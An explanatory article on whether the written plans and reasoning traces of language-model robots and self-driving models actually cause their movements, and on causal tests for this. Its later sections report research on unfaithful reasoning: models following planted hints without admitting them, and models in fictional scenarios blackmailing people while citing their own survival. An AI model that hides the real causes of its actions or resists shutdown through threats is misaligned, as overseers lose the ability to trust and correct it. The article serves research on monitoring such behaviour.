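# Do a robot's stated reasons explain its actions? Chain-of-thought and plan rationales in language-model robots

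## How language-model robots plan, explain and act

A language-model robot is a machine whose movements depend at least partly on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Research groups and companies now use such models to run robot arms, humanoids and self-driving cars. Many of these machines generate text before they move, such as a list of steps or a sentence about what comes next, and their makers often present this text as an explanation of the movement.

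*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case where a robot's action doesn't match its stated plan. Someone tells a robot arm to put the alphabet soup and the butter in a basket. The model that controls the arm writes a plan that ends with "Now I need to pick up the soup", but the arm then grasps the cream cheese.

The sentence states the job correctly but is wrong about the arm's next movement. Whether it explains the grasp is unclear, because at least two accounts fit. The words may have had no influence, and the arm went to the cream cheese because similar scenes in its training ended there. Or the words may have steered the arm, but the part of the model that turns words into motion misidentified the cream cheese as soup. The text and a video are not enough to tell which happened. Wu and colleagues, whose remedy (SEAL) selects movements that match the plan, found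 that most failures in their own system came in the step from plan to movement. The written plans were right every time on familiar tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that many groups use to test robot arms.

### The parts of the system

A *policy* is the learned program that turns a robot's observation and instruction into movements. The *observation* is what the robot senses, namely camera images and the position of its own body. The *instruction* is the request in ordinary words, such as "clean the table".

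A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy built from a model that has already learned from images and text. Developers train that model further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs movements. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenVLA, an open-source model, outputs movements. It represents each movement as seven numbers, sorts each number into one of 256 bins, and outputs the bins one after another, as it would words. Other policies output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movements, all at once.

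A plain VLA goes straight from image and instruction to movement. A reasoning VLA first writes a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, after the practice of having a language model work through a problem in writing before it answers. The format varies. The policy of Wu and colleagues writes under three headings: the plans for the whole task, what it has done so far, and what it needs to do now. The policy of Zawalski and colleagues rephrases the task, lists a plan, picks the current subtask, names a small motion such as "move left", and gives the pixel position of the gripper and a labelled box around every object in view. This takes about 350 tokens (the word-fragments that a language model reads and writes), while the movement alone takes seven. Because the extra writing slows the robot down, Zawalski and colleagues held parts of the trace fixed for five steps at a time in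 their main experiments, so some of the text beside a given movement may be several steps old.

In Wu and colleagues' notation, the two designs differ only slightly. Here *o* is the observation, *g* the instruction, *r* the trace and *a* the action. A plain VLA samples its action from a probability distribution π(*a* | *o*, *g*), so the action depends on the observation and the instruction. A reasoning VLA first samples new text from π(*r* | *o*, *r′*, *g*), where *r′* is the previous text, and then samples an action from π(*a* | *o*, *r*, *g*). The text is now an input to the action, but so are the image and the instruction. Training may teach the policy to rely on the text heavily, slightly or not at all. Every policy of this form has a *bypass* available, which is a route from image or instruction to movement that skips the text.

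A self-driving car fits the same description, since it takes in camera images and produces a path along the road. The engineering of cars and other robots has also converged. In *Enable Reasoning-Based Robotic Navigation with NVIDIA Alpamayo*, NVIDIA (2026) announced in December that it had extended its Alpamayo driving models to humanoids, four-legged robots and industrial vehicles. The new version takes camera images and a spoken-style instruction and predicts waypoints, which a separate motion controller follows.

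### Where an explanation can arise

In a *modular planner*, a language model writes the steps and separate skills or controllers carry them out. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planning model that Google DeepMind released in July 2026, works this way. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* explains that developers register a VLA or a piece of navigation software as a tool, which the planner calls step by step. The Gemini Robotics Team's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on an earlier generation, gives an example in which a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. The planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then writes "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model receives that line as its instruction in place of the user's request, so the line helps direct what the robot does. But the plan has no detail about how to handle the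 jacket, so if the gripper closes on the wrong sleeve, the plan doesn't explain why.

The policy that makes the movements can also write text. In the suitcase example, the action model breaks its instruction into smaller steps, such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe", and sometimes into individual movements, such as "move the gripper to the left". It adds this text to its own input before it acts. Alpamayo 2 Super, a large NVIDIA driving model, has separate parts for reasoning and action. According to NVIDIA's developer guide, a reasoner with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) interprets the camera video, the language input and the car's recent motion, and can write a trace. An "action expert" with 2 billion parameters then produces the path. The expert works from the reasoner's internal numerical representation, while a person reads only the written trace.

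A *post-hoc explanation* is written after the same model or another one has chosen the action. Alpamayo 2 Super can answer questions about a driving scene, and NVIDIA suggests using this to inspect why a policy behaved as it did. The model also labels driving clips for use as training data. By default, it receives a clip together with the path the car took next, and writes down causes for that path. Where no such recording exists, NVIDIA's sample code has the model predict a path, then feeds the prediction back in as if it had been observed and asks for its causes. In both cases, the path is set before the model writes any reasons. This is an acceptable way to make labels, but the output has the same name, "Chain-of-Causation", as the trace the model writes while driving, and the two would look alike in print.

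### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds right to a reader, whatever produced the action. It is *faithful* if it reports what produced the action.

An explanation can be plausible and match a robot's movement but still be unfaithful, because it doesn't give the real cause. Suppose a car slows near a crossing and its trace mentions a pedestrian at the kerb. If the car would have slowed just as much with the kerb empty, because the vehicle in front had its brake lights on, the explanation is unfaithful.

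A stated reason can also sound absurd and still explain the action. When Zawalski and colleagues asked their robot to pick up a screwdriver, it reached for a hammer, which it had labelled "screwdriver" in its trace. The wrong label quite likely explains the failure, but Zawalski and colleagues reached this diagnosis by reading the trace. They do not report correcting that label alone to see whether the arm would then go elsewhere.

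The label and the reach may also both result from one earlier misreading of the image. The text would then describe the cause correctly without having contributed to the movement. Such text is nearly as useful for diagnosing the error as text that did contribute, but correcting it would not fix the robot's behaviour.

Robotics papers sometimes use "faithful" in another sense, which is easy to confuse with the causal one. Wu and colleagues define faithfulness for robots as the expectation that the movements will reliably produce the outcomes in the text. This is *text-action agreement*, the degree to which the movement matches the text, and many papers call it alignment. The soup robot's movements don't match its text. The car's movements at the crossing do, but its explanation is still unfaithful in the causal sense. Agreement is much easier to measure, since one can watch the robot and compare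 its movements with the text, and this is presumably one reason researchers so often measure it instead of causal faithfulness.

### What developers claim

The embodied chain-of-thought work is the most careful of these studies. Zawalski and colleagues write that the trace helps people "better understand the decisions the policy takes", but warn that reading it is not a "bullet-proof" method, because the policy could write one plan and carry out another. In practice, they find that traces "often correlate strongly" with actions. They don't quantify this correlation, and correlation again shows only that traces and actions agree.

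Google DeepMind went further in its *Gemini Robotics 1.5* report, which says that thinking before acting "significantly improves interpretability" because people can inspect the robot's planned actions and predict its next steps. The report adds that this transparency enhances trust and safety. In the company's launch announcement, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, Parada (2025) wrote that the model can explain its thinking in natural language, "making its decisions more transparent". An undated Google DeepMind product page says the robot explains its approach "while taking action".

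The evidence in the report, which the team itself calls qualitative, is weaker than the claim. In its best example, a water bottle slips from a humanoid's right hand and lands near the left, and the next line of the trace is about picking it up with the left hand. The trace clearly reflects what happened, but a policy that reacted only to the camera image could have made the same recovery. In the team's tests, the robots also made noticeably more progress on multi-step tasks with thinking switched on than with it off. This shows that the thinking has an effect, but not that each sentence gives the reason for the movement after it.

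*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the newest release, whose models let robots "reason through every movement", from walking to tying knots. It does not repeat the promise of transparency.

NVIDIA has made the boldest claims. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January that Alpamayo allows cars to "explain their driving decisions" (quoted in IT-Online, *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development*, 2026). The guide to Alpamayo 2 Super describes the trace as providing "insights into why a driving decision was made", and NVIDIA advertised "inspectable decisions" in the commercial launch post.

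NVIDIA checks the quality of these reasons mostly by comparing them with labels for recorded scenes. On the company's own reasoning benchmark, Alpamayo 2 Super scores 0.433, while GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model that supplies no driving path in that comparison, scores 0.502. A model can evidently do well on this test by writing good reasons for driving that it has no part in. The score may be a fair measure of how well a model understands traffic, and it helps show whether an explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the explanation is faithful.

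Alpamayo 2 Edge, a small version for use inside the vehicle, writes reasoning only when needed, to save computing time during routine driving, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). This is sensible because the car has to turn camera images into a path in well under a second, but it leaves some of the car's movements without a stated reason.

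### Who needs to know the cause

Developers need to know why a robot failed so they can repair the right part. When the Gemini Robotics Team tested its planner and action model together on long tasks, 22% of attempts failed. Wrong plans or instructions accounted for 9 percentage points, failed movements for another 9, and ending a step too early or too late for the remaining 4. Developers would correct bad plans by working on the planner and bad grasps by working on the action model. NVIDIA similarly recommends using its reasoning traces to find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. But if a trace had no influence on the car's movement, a developer who relies on it may spend months improving the reasoning without changing how the car drives.

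A person standing next to a robot can often use its stated plan without knowing what caused the movement. If the robot writes "left hand" and then moves its left hand, the bystander knows where not to stand. This works only as long as text and movement agree, and Wu and colleagues found mismatches especially common with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and instructions. A warning would be most useful in those situations. A user who wants to correct the robot by talking to it needs more than agreement, because the correction has to change the movement.

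An explanation that is merely plausible is almost useless to an accident investigator. Suppose the log of a crashed car contains the line "slowing for the cyclist". The investigator has to establish whether the cyclist affected the car's path, because improving cyclist detection would be pointless if the braking depended on something else. The investigator would also want to know whether the line was written before the car moved or afterwards, in reply to a question. NVIDIA already feeds its reasoning traces into Halos, its safety-validation system, and links them to the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles.

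## How to test whether a stated reason caused an action

Suppose a car's log contains the line "a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb, so I will slow down", and the car did slow down. To find out whether the line explains the braking, an engineer has three questions to answer:

1. Did the pedestrian lead the model to write the line?
2. Did the line change what the car did?
3. If it did, was that because of its meaning, or would other words in the same place have done much the same?

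Whether a stated reason is accurate and whether it caused the action are separate questions. A model that detects a pedestrian and writes about her may still choose its action from the image alone. A model that habitually mentions pedestrians at every crossing may brake on an empty road because of its own sentence. Text can also affect a car's driving regardless of what the text means. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested one driving model that shortened its path about as much with the words of its text shuffled as with them in order.

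Many papers don't address these questions. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) sampled one year's research and counted 27 papers on autonomous systems that used chain of thought, 17 of which presented it as a way to make the system interpretable.

### Three causal arrangements

Three different arrangements of cause and effect could produce the same log.

- *Through the text:* the scene and the instruction lead the model to write the text, and the text determines the action.
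- *Beside the text:* the scene and the instruction lead to the text and, by a separate route, to the action. The two agree because they have the same causes.
- *Text after action:* the scene and the instruction determine the action, and the model then writes text to suit it.

We can distinguish these arrangements by intervening, but not by watching a recording of the car. Overwriting the text changes the movement only in arrangements where the action depends on the text. Erasing the pedestrian from the image may change the movement in any arrangement. Forcing a different action and then letting the model write changes the text to match only in arrangements where the text comes after the action.

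A system's design sometimes shows whether its stated reasons could have caused its actions. In the driving model OmniDrive, the planning component doesn't receive the written reasoning, so the text can't cause the action. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) excluded OmniDrive from its text-editing experiments for this reason. When Alpamayo 2 Super labels driving clips, its text comes after the action, so it can't have caused the action either. In most reasoning vision-language-action models, the component that produces the movement receives both the text and the image, so the text can influence the action, but the image can also influence it directly.

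The fact that a stated reason comes before an action is only weak evidence that it caused the action, because a model can write its reasons first even when its internal processing has already fixed the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call such text "post-hoc" even though it precedes the answer.

### A strict definition of faithfulness

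Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, turn the "through the text" arrangement into a formal requirement. They write *o* for the observation, *z* for the trace and *a* for the action. A policy that writes before it acts then has the form

p(*a*, *z* | *o*) = p(*a* | *z*, *o*) · p(*z* | *o*).

This is the same two-step process that Wu and colleagues' notation describes. It holds even for a policy whose text has no effect on its actions, because p(*a* | *z*, *o*) can be the same for every text *z*.

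The strict version divides the trace into a description of the scene (*z*₁), a justification (*z*₂) and a decision such as "yield" or "turn right" (*z*₃). A faithful policy would have to satisfy

p(*a*, *z* | *o*) = p(*z*₁ | *o*) · p(*z*₂ | *z*₁) · p(*z*₃ | *z*₂) · p(*a* | *z*₃).

Each step depends only on the step before it. The observation is an input only to the first step, and the action depends only on the final decision.

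The notation do(*z* = *z′*) describes the matching experiment, in which someone overwrites the trace with *z′* regardless of what the model would have written. This differs from looking through the logs for cases of *z′*. Cars that write "turn right" mostly do so where the road bends right, so the words and the turn go together even if the words do nothing. Overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" on a straight road breaks that link. For the final decision, the strict definition requires that

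p(*a* | do(*z*₃ = *z*₃′), *o*, *z*₁, *z*₂) = p(*a* | *z*₃′).

The car must turn right, and nothing in the image may pull it back into its lane.

Foutter and colleagues consider this impractical to optimise directly in training, so they check consistency instead. They compare five pairs: scene and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path. A trace passes only if all five pairs agree. They also train a critic, Pinocchio, to judge the pairs. They prove that, given a perfect judge, a policy that meets the strict definition always passes. But a policy can also pass every check without meeting that definition, if it chooses its path from the image and also writes a coherent account that suits the path. Overwriting that account would not change the path.

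The proof that consistency is necessary depends on the easily missed assumption that each step follows from the last according to the ordinary meaning of the words. This assumption excludes a policy that turns left whenever its text reads "turn right" and right whenever its text reads "turn left". Such a policy's action depends entirely on the text, as the formula requires, but its text and path never agree.

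Taken literally, the strict chain, in which the observation affects the action only through the stated reason, is too strict a requirement for a robot. A car that computed its path from the words "turn right" alone would have no information about how sharply the road bends. Foutter and colleagues call the assumption strong, and the policies they train keep the observation as an input to the action.

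A more reasonable requirement is that the text determine the part of the action it describes. If changing "proceed" to "yield" in the same scene reliably makes the car brake instead of driving on, the word helps explain the braking, even though the exact path comes from the image. An accident investigator may need less, because a stated reason that names the right cause is useful even if it did not affect the action.

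### A worked example

Two imaginary robot arms, A and B, each have a tin of soup and a packet of butter within reach. Each is told to pick up the soup, and in 100 trials its policy writes "pick up the soup" every time. Each arm takes the soup in 95 trials and goes to the butter in two of the other five. Text-action agreement is therefore 95% for both arms.

A researcher now replaces "soup" with "butter" in the text, leaves the image and the instruction alone, and runs 100 more trials. Arm A takes the butter 90 times and arm B takes it 4 times. The effect of the text is the difference between two rates:

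effect = p(butter | do(text = "butter")) − p(butter | do(text = "soup"))

- Arm A: 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88
- Arm B: 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02

The edit adds 88 percentage points for arm A and two for arm B. An increase of two points in 100 trials could easily be chance. Arm B's text matched its movement as often as arm A's did, but had almost no influence on it.

The result for arm A doesn't show how much of the sentence mattered. The arm may go to the butter whenever the word "butter" appears, so "leave the butter where it is" would send it there too. This is plausible because *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) summarises evidence that one robot-arm policy responds to object names but not to the order or coherence of the text. If arm B kept taking the soup, it was probably following the instruction, which contains the word "soup". With a vaguer instruction, the text might have had more influence on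 the action.

### The tests one by one

Many of the tests researchers now run on robots derive from ones Lanham and colleagues devised for question-answering models. Each test changes something and compares the new action with the old one.

**Cutting the reasoning short** can show when the action was settled. The researcher stops the trace after each sentence and has the policy act on the text so far. If the robot moves the same way after one sentence as after ten, the last nine weren't needed for that movement, though they may still be true. The first sentence may have been unnecessary too.

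**Deleting the reasoning text**, or replacing it with a row of dots, shows whether the policy's actions depend on having any reasoning text. Manalu and colleagues do both, matching the dots to the length of the original. Length matters because each extra token, whatever it is, gives a model more computation before it acts. A large change after deletion is only weak evidence that the reasons mattered, because a policy that was never trained on empty traces may handle them badly.

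**Changing the meaning** comes closest to testing the reason itself. Manalu and colleagues have a language model rewrite the decision ("nudge right" for "nudge left"), negate it with a template, or bring in a decision from another scene. Any rewording may disturb the path a little, so they also paraphrase the text without changing its meaning and subtract the effect of that:

Δ = *d*(changed meaning) − *d*(paraphrase)

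Here *d* is the distance between the path the car plans after the edit and the path it planned from its own text. If a reversed decision moves the path by 0.5 metres on average and a paraphrase moves it by 0.4, only 0.1 metres counts as an effect of meaning. To judge the size of that effect, Manalu and colleagues compare it with how far the same model's path moves when the camera images are blanked out.

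Researchers also have to check which way the path moved, because distance doesn't measure direction. If a car's text changes from "left" to "right" and the car then swerves further left, it scores as high as a car that goes right.

**Shuffled words and gibberish** help to check whether an apparent effect of a stated reason comes from its meaning. If a shuffled sentence works as well as the original, grammar and word order didn't matter, though individual words may have. Nguyen and colleagues also filled the trace with a single repeated word. Any effect that remains after this change is very unlikely to come from reasoning. A finding that gibberish has no effect is less conclusive, because a policy might ignore nonsense and still use a proper sentence.

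**Re-inserting the model's own text** is a control for the editing procedure. The software has to interrupt the model, swap the text and continue, which could itself disturb the movement. Nguyen and colleagues therefore take out the model's own text, put it back unchanged and compare the results. The difference was exactly zero in all 24 of their experiments, so the effects they report come from the edits. This control tests only the software, not whether the model uses its text.

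**Editing the scene** tests whether a pedestrian in the image led the model to write about one. The researcher changes the image and has the model write and act again. Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in the text from the camera frames, along with its shadow and reflections, and discarded scenes where traces of it remained, such as tail-light glare. Foutter and colleagues instead used an image model to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 recorded scenes. If the text and the path both change, both depend on the object, but the image may have changed the path directly rather than through the text.

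To separate the two routes, researchers have to change the scene and the text independently. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, give the formulas, which come from a method called causal mediation analysis. They apply them to text-only models, but the same formulas fit the car. Let *x* be the scene with the pedestrian and *x′* the scene without her. Let *c* and *c′* be the traces that the model writes for each, and p(*x*, *c*) the probability that the car brakes. Then, averaged over many scenes,

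direct effect = p(*x′*, *c*) − p(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = p(*x*, *c′*) − p(*x*, *c*).

To measure the direct effect, the researcher removes the pedestrian but keeps the text the model wrote when the pedestrian was there. To measure the indirect effect, she keeps the pedestrian but inserts the text the model writes for the empty road. If only the direct effect is large, the pedestrian affects the braking by a route that doesn't go through the text. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) uses a similar method with a robot arm, giving the policy a corrupted instruction together with the text it writes for the correct one.

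### Two sources of false verdicts

A sound experiment can still lead to a wrong conclusion. One common reason is that the robot's inputs are redundant. When a pedestrian is in plain view, the image and the written rationale give a car the same information, so it may brake just as hard with the rationale deleted. An engineer could conclude that the rationale has no influence, although it might have determined whether the car braked if fog had hidden the pedestrian.

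Nguyen and colleagues warn that a strong visual signal can hide the text's effect on an action, so they ran many of their edits on empty roads before putting obstacles back. With one model, a false "road is clear" led the car to hit a pedestrian near the kerb but had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. A finding about whether a policy's text affects its actions may therefore apply only to some scenes.

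The other reason is that an edit may be unlike anything the model would write. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured this in text-only models, using fictional scenarios in which the models tend to blackmail someone. The researchers inserted sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. These had little effect when they were handwritten or taken from another model, or from the same model in another context. The researchers then had the model generate many continuations from the point of the edit and kept those with the intended meaning. These changed behaviour far more, and in some cases stopped the blackmail completely. A researcher who used only handwritten edits would have badly underestimated the influence of the text.

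Unfamiliar input can also exaggerate the influence of text. NVIDIA trained its Alpamayo models on real-world data, but Nguyen and colleagues had to test them in CARLA, a driving simulator. They suspect that the models' vision worked less well there, making the models rely more on the text, so they treat their effect sizes as upper bounds.

Generating natural replacements, as Macar and colleagues did, looks like the best way to avoid artificial edits, but it won't always work on a robot. If a policy with a tin of soup in view never writes "butter" in a thousand attempts, the researcher has to write the replacement by hand.

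### What research on text-only models has found

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished plausible from faithful explanations in 2020, before there were language-model robots. Lanham and colleagues adopted their definition of faithfulness.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models prompts whose worked examples favoured a particular answer. The models tended to give that answer and justify it without mentioning the examples. Nguyen and colleagues report that such cues shifted answers by up to 36%. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes this as a test of the simple chain from question to reasoning to answer, which the models failed because the examples also influenced their answers.

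Lanham and colleagues ran tests the same year, mostly on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The written reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that the extra computation alone improves accuracy. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording.

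On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger one did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model that can already answer confidently relies less on its written reasoning. They concede that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning, so their tests can rule out some kinds of unfaithfulness but can't prove that a trace is faithful.

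In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested later models, which had been trained to reason at length before answering. It gave them questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. The models often followed the hint without mentioning it, according to the summary in a LessWrong post, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*. Foutter and colleagues cite work that also found unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings, without planted hints.

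*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a hint test on open-weight models. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint swayed the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. When the reasoning did acknowledge it, the answer left it out 55.4% of the time. A robot operator who sees only a short summary of the reasoning could miss just as much.

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling all such text unfaithful. They argue that an explanation that leaves out the hint is incomplete but may still report part of what produced the answer. On their three smaller models, at least 80% of the traces failed the hint test. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the program that looked for mentions of the hint missed many of them. When they computed the indirect effect, they found that traces that didn't mention the hint still carried part of its influence to the answer. They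 also found that if a model writes 16 traces for the same question, the chance that at least one mentions the hint approaches 90% in the best case, though this is little help to someone who has only one trace from a robot.

Macar and colleagues found the same kind of influence by another method. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint and added it, sentence by sentence, to a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Reasoning text can evidently influence a model's answer while omitting what shaped the text itself. Likewise, a robot arm might always act on its stated plan to "pick up the butter", even though the plan omits that the policy chose the butter because it was nearest.

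A stated reason can also have little effect on the action, which is closer to the case of the braking car. In the blackmail scenarios, models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which reads like a motive. Macar and colleagues removed these sentences and had the models continue from that point, repeating this until the idea no longer came back. This hardly changed the rates of blackmail and other responses. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

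The most encouraging evidence comes from tasks that a model can't do without written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated Anthropic's test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) and got the same results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then replaced the simple hints with clues that take some working out, such as a brainteaser inside an email. Among 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, METR found only three where the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

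The standard was lenient enough to pass a trace that claimed the numbers came from a dream but then worked through the sum in the clue. Models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of admitting that they used the clue, even when the clue was hard. METR also used an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise tended to ignore them. Still, another model that read the traces detected 99.3% of the cases of clue use, so the traces were informative even when the models didn't admit to using the clue.

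*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes a related distinction between tasks for which a model *needs* to reason in words and tasks for which it merely tends to. Many robot movements probably belong to the second kind. A plain VLA can pick up a tin of soup without writing anything, so a reasoning VLA doesn't need to use its text for the same grasp. The text is more likely to affect the action when a robot packs for a trip after checking a weather forecast, because the camera image doesn't show that it will rain in London. This is especially so if the written step is the only instruction the action model receives.

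## Planners that pass written steps to separate robot skills

A modular planner's written steps are commands, so they affect the robot's movement by design. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" The planner takes this request, often with a camera image or a list of the objects in view, and either writes a next step or scores steps that engineers wrote in advance. The software sends the chosen step, say "pick up the sponge", to a library of skills or a second policy, which moves the robot. A detector or a person may then report what happened, and this report is added to the planner's input before it chooses the next step.

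The log of a robot like this is good evidence of what the planner ordered. If the software passes the line "pick up the sponge" to the arm, we know that line was the command without having to test it by editing the text. But the line doesn't show why the planner chose a sponge over a cloth, or whether the arm picked the sponge up.

### SayCan and its two scores

SayCan is an early system of this kind, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues describe in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). It ran on a wheeled, one-armed robot in an office kitchen. Its language model, Google's PaLM, receives the request and the steps chosen so far, but no image of the kitchen. It doesn't write freely. It assigns each available skill description a probability of being the right next step. A separate *value function*, trained on successful and failed attempts, takes the robot's current observation and estimates the chance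 that the skill would succeed from there. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and picks the step with the highest product:

next step = the ℓ that maximises p(ℓ | *i*) × p(success | *s*, ℓ)

Here ℓ is the description of a skill, *i* is the request and the earlier steps, and *s* is the current state of the robot and its surroundings. The robot carries out the step, SayCan adds it to the text, and the process repeats until "done" gets the highest score.

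The numbers in this example are invented. A user has spilled a drink and asks for something to clean it up. The robot is at a counter that holds a sponge, a roll of paper towels and an apple.

| Candidate step | Language score | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| pick up the paper towels | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

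The language model scores the sponge twice as high as the paper towels, but the robot takes the towels because the sponge is wedged behind a kettle and the value function gives a grasp a low chance of success. Suppose the screen shows the rationale "The user has spilled a drink, so I will bring something that soaks up liquid." This is true and helps explain why the robot didn't bring the apple, but it doesn't explain why the robot left the sponge, which soaks up liquid just as well. If someone moves the kettle and the sponge's chance of success rises above 0.45, the robot will take the sponge, and the same rationale will still fit. The rationale couldn't have mentioned the kettle, because the language model had no information about it.

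An experiment by Ahn and colleagues shows that the second factor, the value function, often matters. They gave SayCan 101 instructions and had three people judge each plan. SayCan produced correct plans for 84% of the instructions when it used both factors and 67% when it used only the language score. The value function therefore changed the plan for at least one instruction in six. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, for instructions where the right plan depended on the state of the robot and the kitchen, although there were only 11 of these.

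One version of SayCan writes a rationale. Plain SayCan handled negation badly (as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple"), so Ahn and colleagues had the language model write an "Explanation" first and then score the steps with that explanation in its input. When asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the model wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and the robot's plan began with finding one. The explanation can change which step is chosen, but only through the language score. It doesn't affect the estimated chance that a step will succeed, and it contains no information about that chance.

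Google Research's *PaLM-SayCan*, a public demonstration page, shows these explanations next to the scores for each step and calls the system "highly interpretable". The claim is fair for the scores, because an engineer who has both numbers for every candidate step can work out which factor decided the choice, as in the table above, and calculate what the robot would have done with different numbers. It is less fair for the explanations. In one example, the user dislikes caffeinated soda and wants something else to drink. The explanation is that the user wants a drink that isn't caffeinated, so the robot will bring water. This doesn't explain why lime soda, which SayCan treated as caffeine-free in the other example, gets a score of 0.00 here. Even the full set of scores doesn't show why the language model gave a step the probability it did.

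Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of SayCan's errors to the language model and 35% to the value functions. On long tasks, the language model mostly failed by ending the plan too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. These two parts choose each step, so the split doesn't cover failures to carry out a correctly chosen step. In the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, 84% of plans were correct but only 74% of tasks succeeded. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. When Ahn and colleagues added drawers, SayCan planned all 21 requests correctly but the robot completed only a third of them, and someone reading only the plans would have missed those failures.

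### Feedback logs and programs

SayCan's language model gets no information about whether a step worked. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added such feedback to the planner's input as text. After each step, a detector might add that the grasp failed, or a person might list the objects in view. The feedback clearly changed what the robot did. In 120 kitchen trials, some of which people deliberately disrupted, SayCan alone completed 30.8% of the tasks, while SayCan with both kinds of feedback completed 60.4%.

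The resulting log shows the information the planner had received when it chose each step, which a rationale may leave out. In one trial, the robot failed to lift a purple block and a person typed that the block was too heavy. The planner's next line was "find a lighter block". The hint is a good candidate for the cause of the new step, but its presence in the log doesn't prove that the planner used it. Huang and colleagues found that their planners sometimes ignored the feedback and proposed skills for objects that weren't there. The detectors could also report a success that never happened, and the log would record it. The kitchen version kept SayCan's value functions, but their estimates never entered the language model's text, so they are missing from the log, just as they are from the rationale about the kettle.

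In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write short Python programs that ran directly on the robot. One program contains the loop `while not detect_object("banana")`, which moves the robot left until its detector finds a banana. Anyone who can read the loop knows what stopped the robot. They also know that it would have kept going without a detection, which prose rarely makes clear.

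Liang and colleagues also show the robot answering a question about why it stopped. The language model writes a new line of code that makes the robot say, "I stopped moving because I saw a banana." The answer matches the loop that had already run, but nothing in the software required it to. The loop is better evidence of why the robot stopped, but it doesn't show whether the detector had mistaken a lemon for a banana, or why the model picked a speed of 0.2 when the user asked for "faster". Where a program calls a ready-made skill, such as putting one object on another, the code also doesn't show how that skill works. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on the first models of that name, still lists generated code as a way to control a robot.

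### What the lower level receives

Most newer systems replace the fixed list of skills with a second learned policy that accepts commands in ordinary words. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes this lower-level policy as acting on both the written step and the observation. The camera image can therefore determine the action regardless of the step. A robot trained mostly on recordings of people clearing whole tables might reach for the nearest plate whatever the command is.

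The systems differ in whether the user's request also reaches the lower level. In *Hi Robot*, a system from the company Physical Intelligence (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), it doesn't. An upper model takes the request and the camera images and writes a short command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". It writes a new command every second, or as soon as the user speaks. The lower policy gets the command, the images and the positions of the robot's joints and gripper.

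Two results suggest that this lower policy follows its commands. When a human expert typed the commands in place of the upper model, the policy carried them out almost flawlessly. When Shi and colleagues instead gave the whole request to a single policy trained on the same data, it often cleared everything from the table, even if the user had asked for only the yellowish things. Short, familiar commands were enough to overcome this evidently strong habit. But Shi and colleagues did not report testing the policy by swapping one command for another in an otherwise identical scene.

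Hi Robot can also talk to the user, but its spoken replies are weaker evidence than its commands. The upper model may include a reply in its output, but the software plays it aloud and deletes it before passing the command to the arm's policy. The reply could therefore affect the arm only by changing the wording of the command, and only if the model wrote the reply first. Hi Robot also learned to speak from replies generated by a separate model. Shi and colleagues showed that model an image and the skill that the robot had performed next, then had it generate a user request and a robot reply that might have led to that skill.

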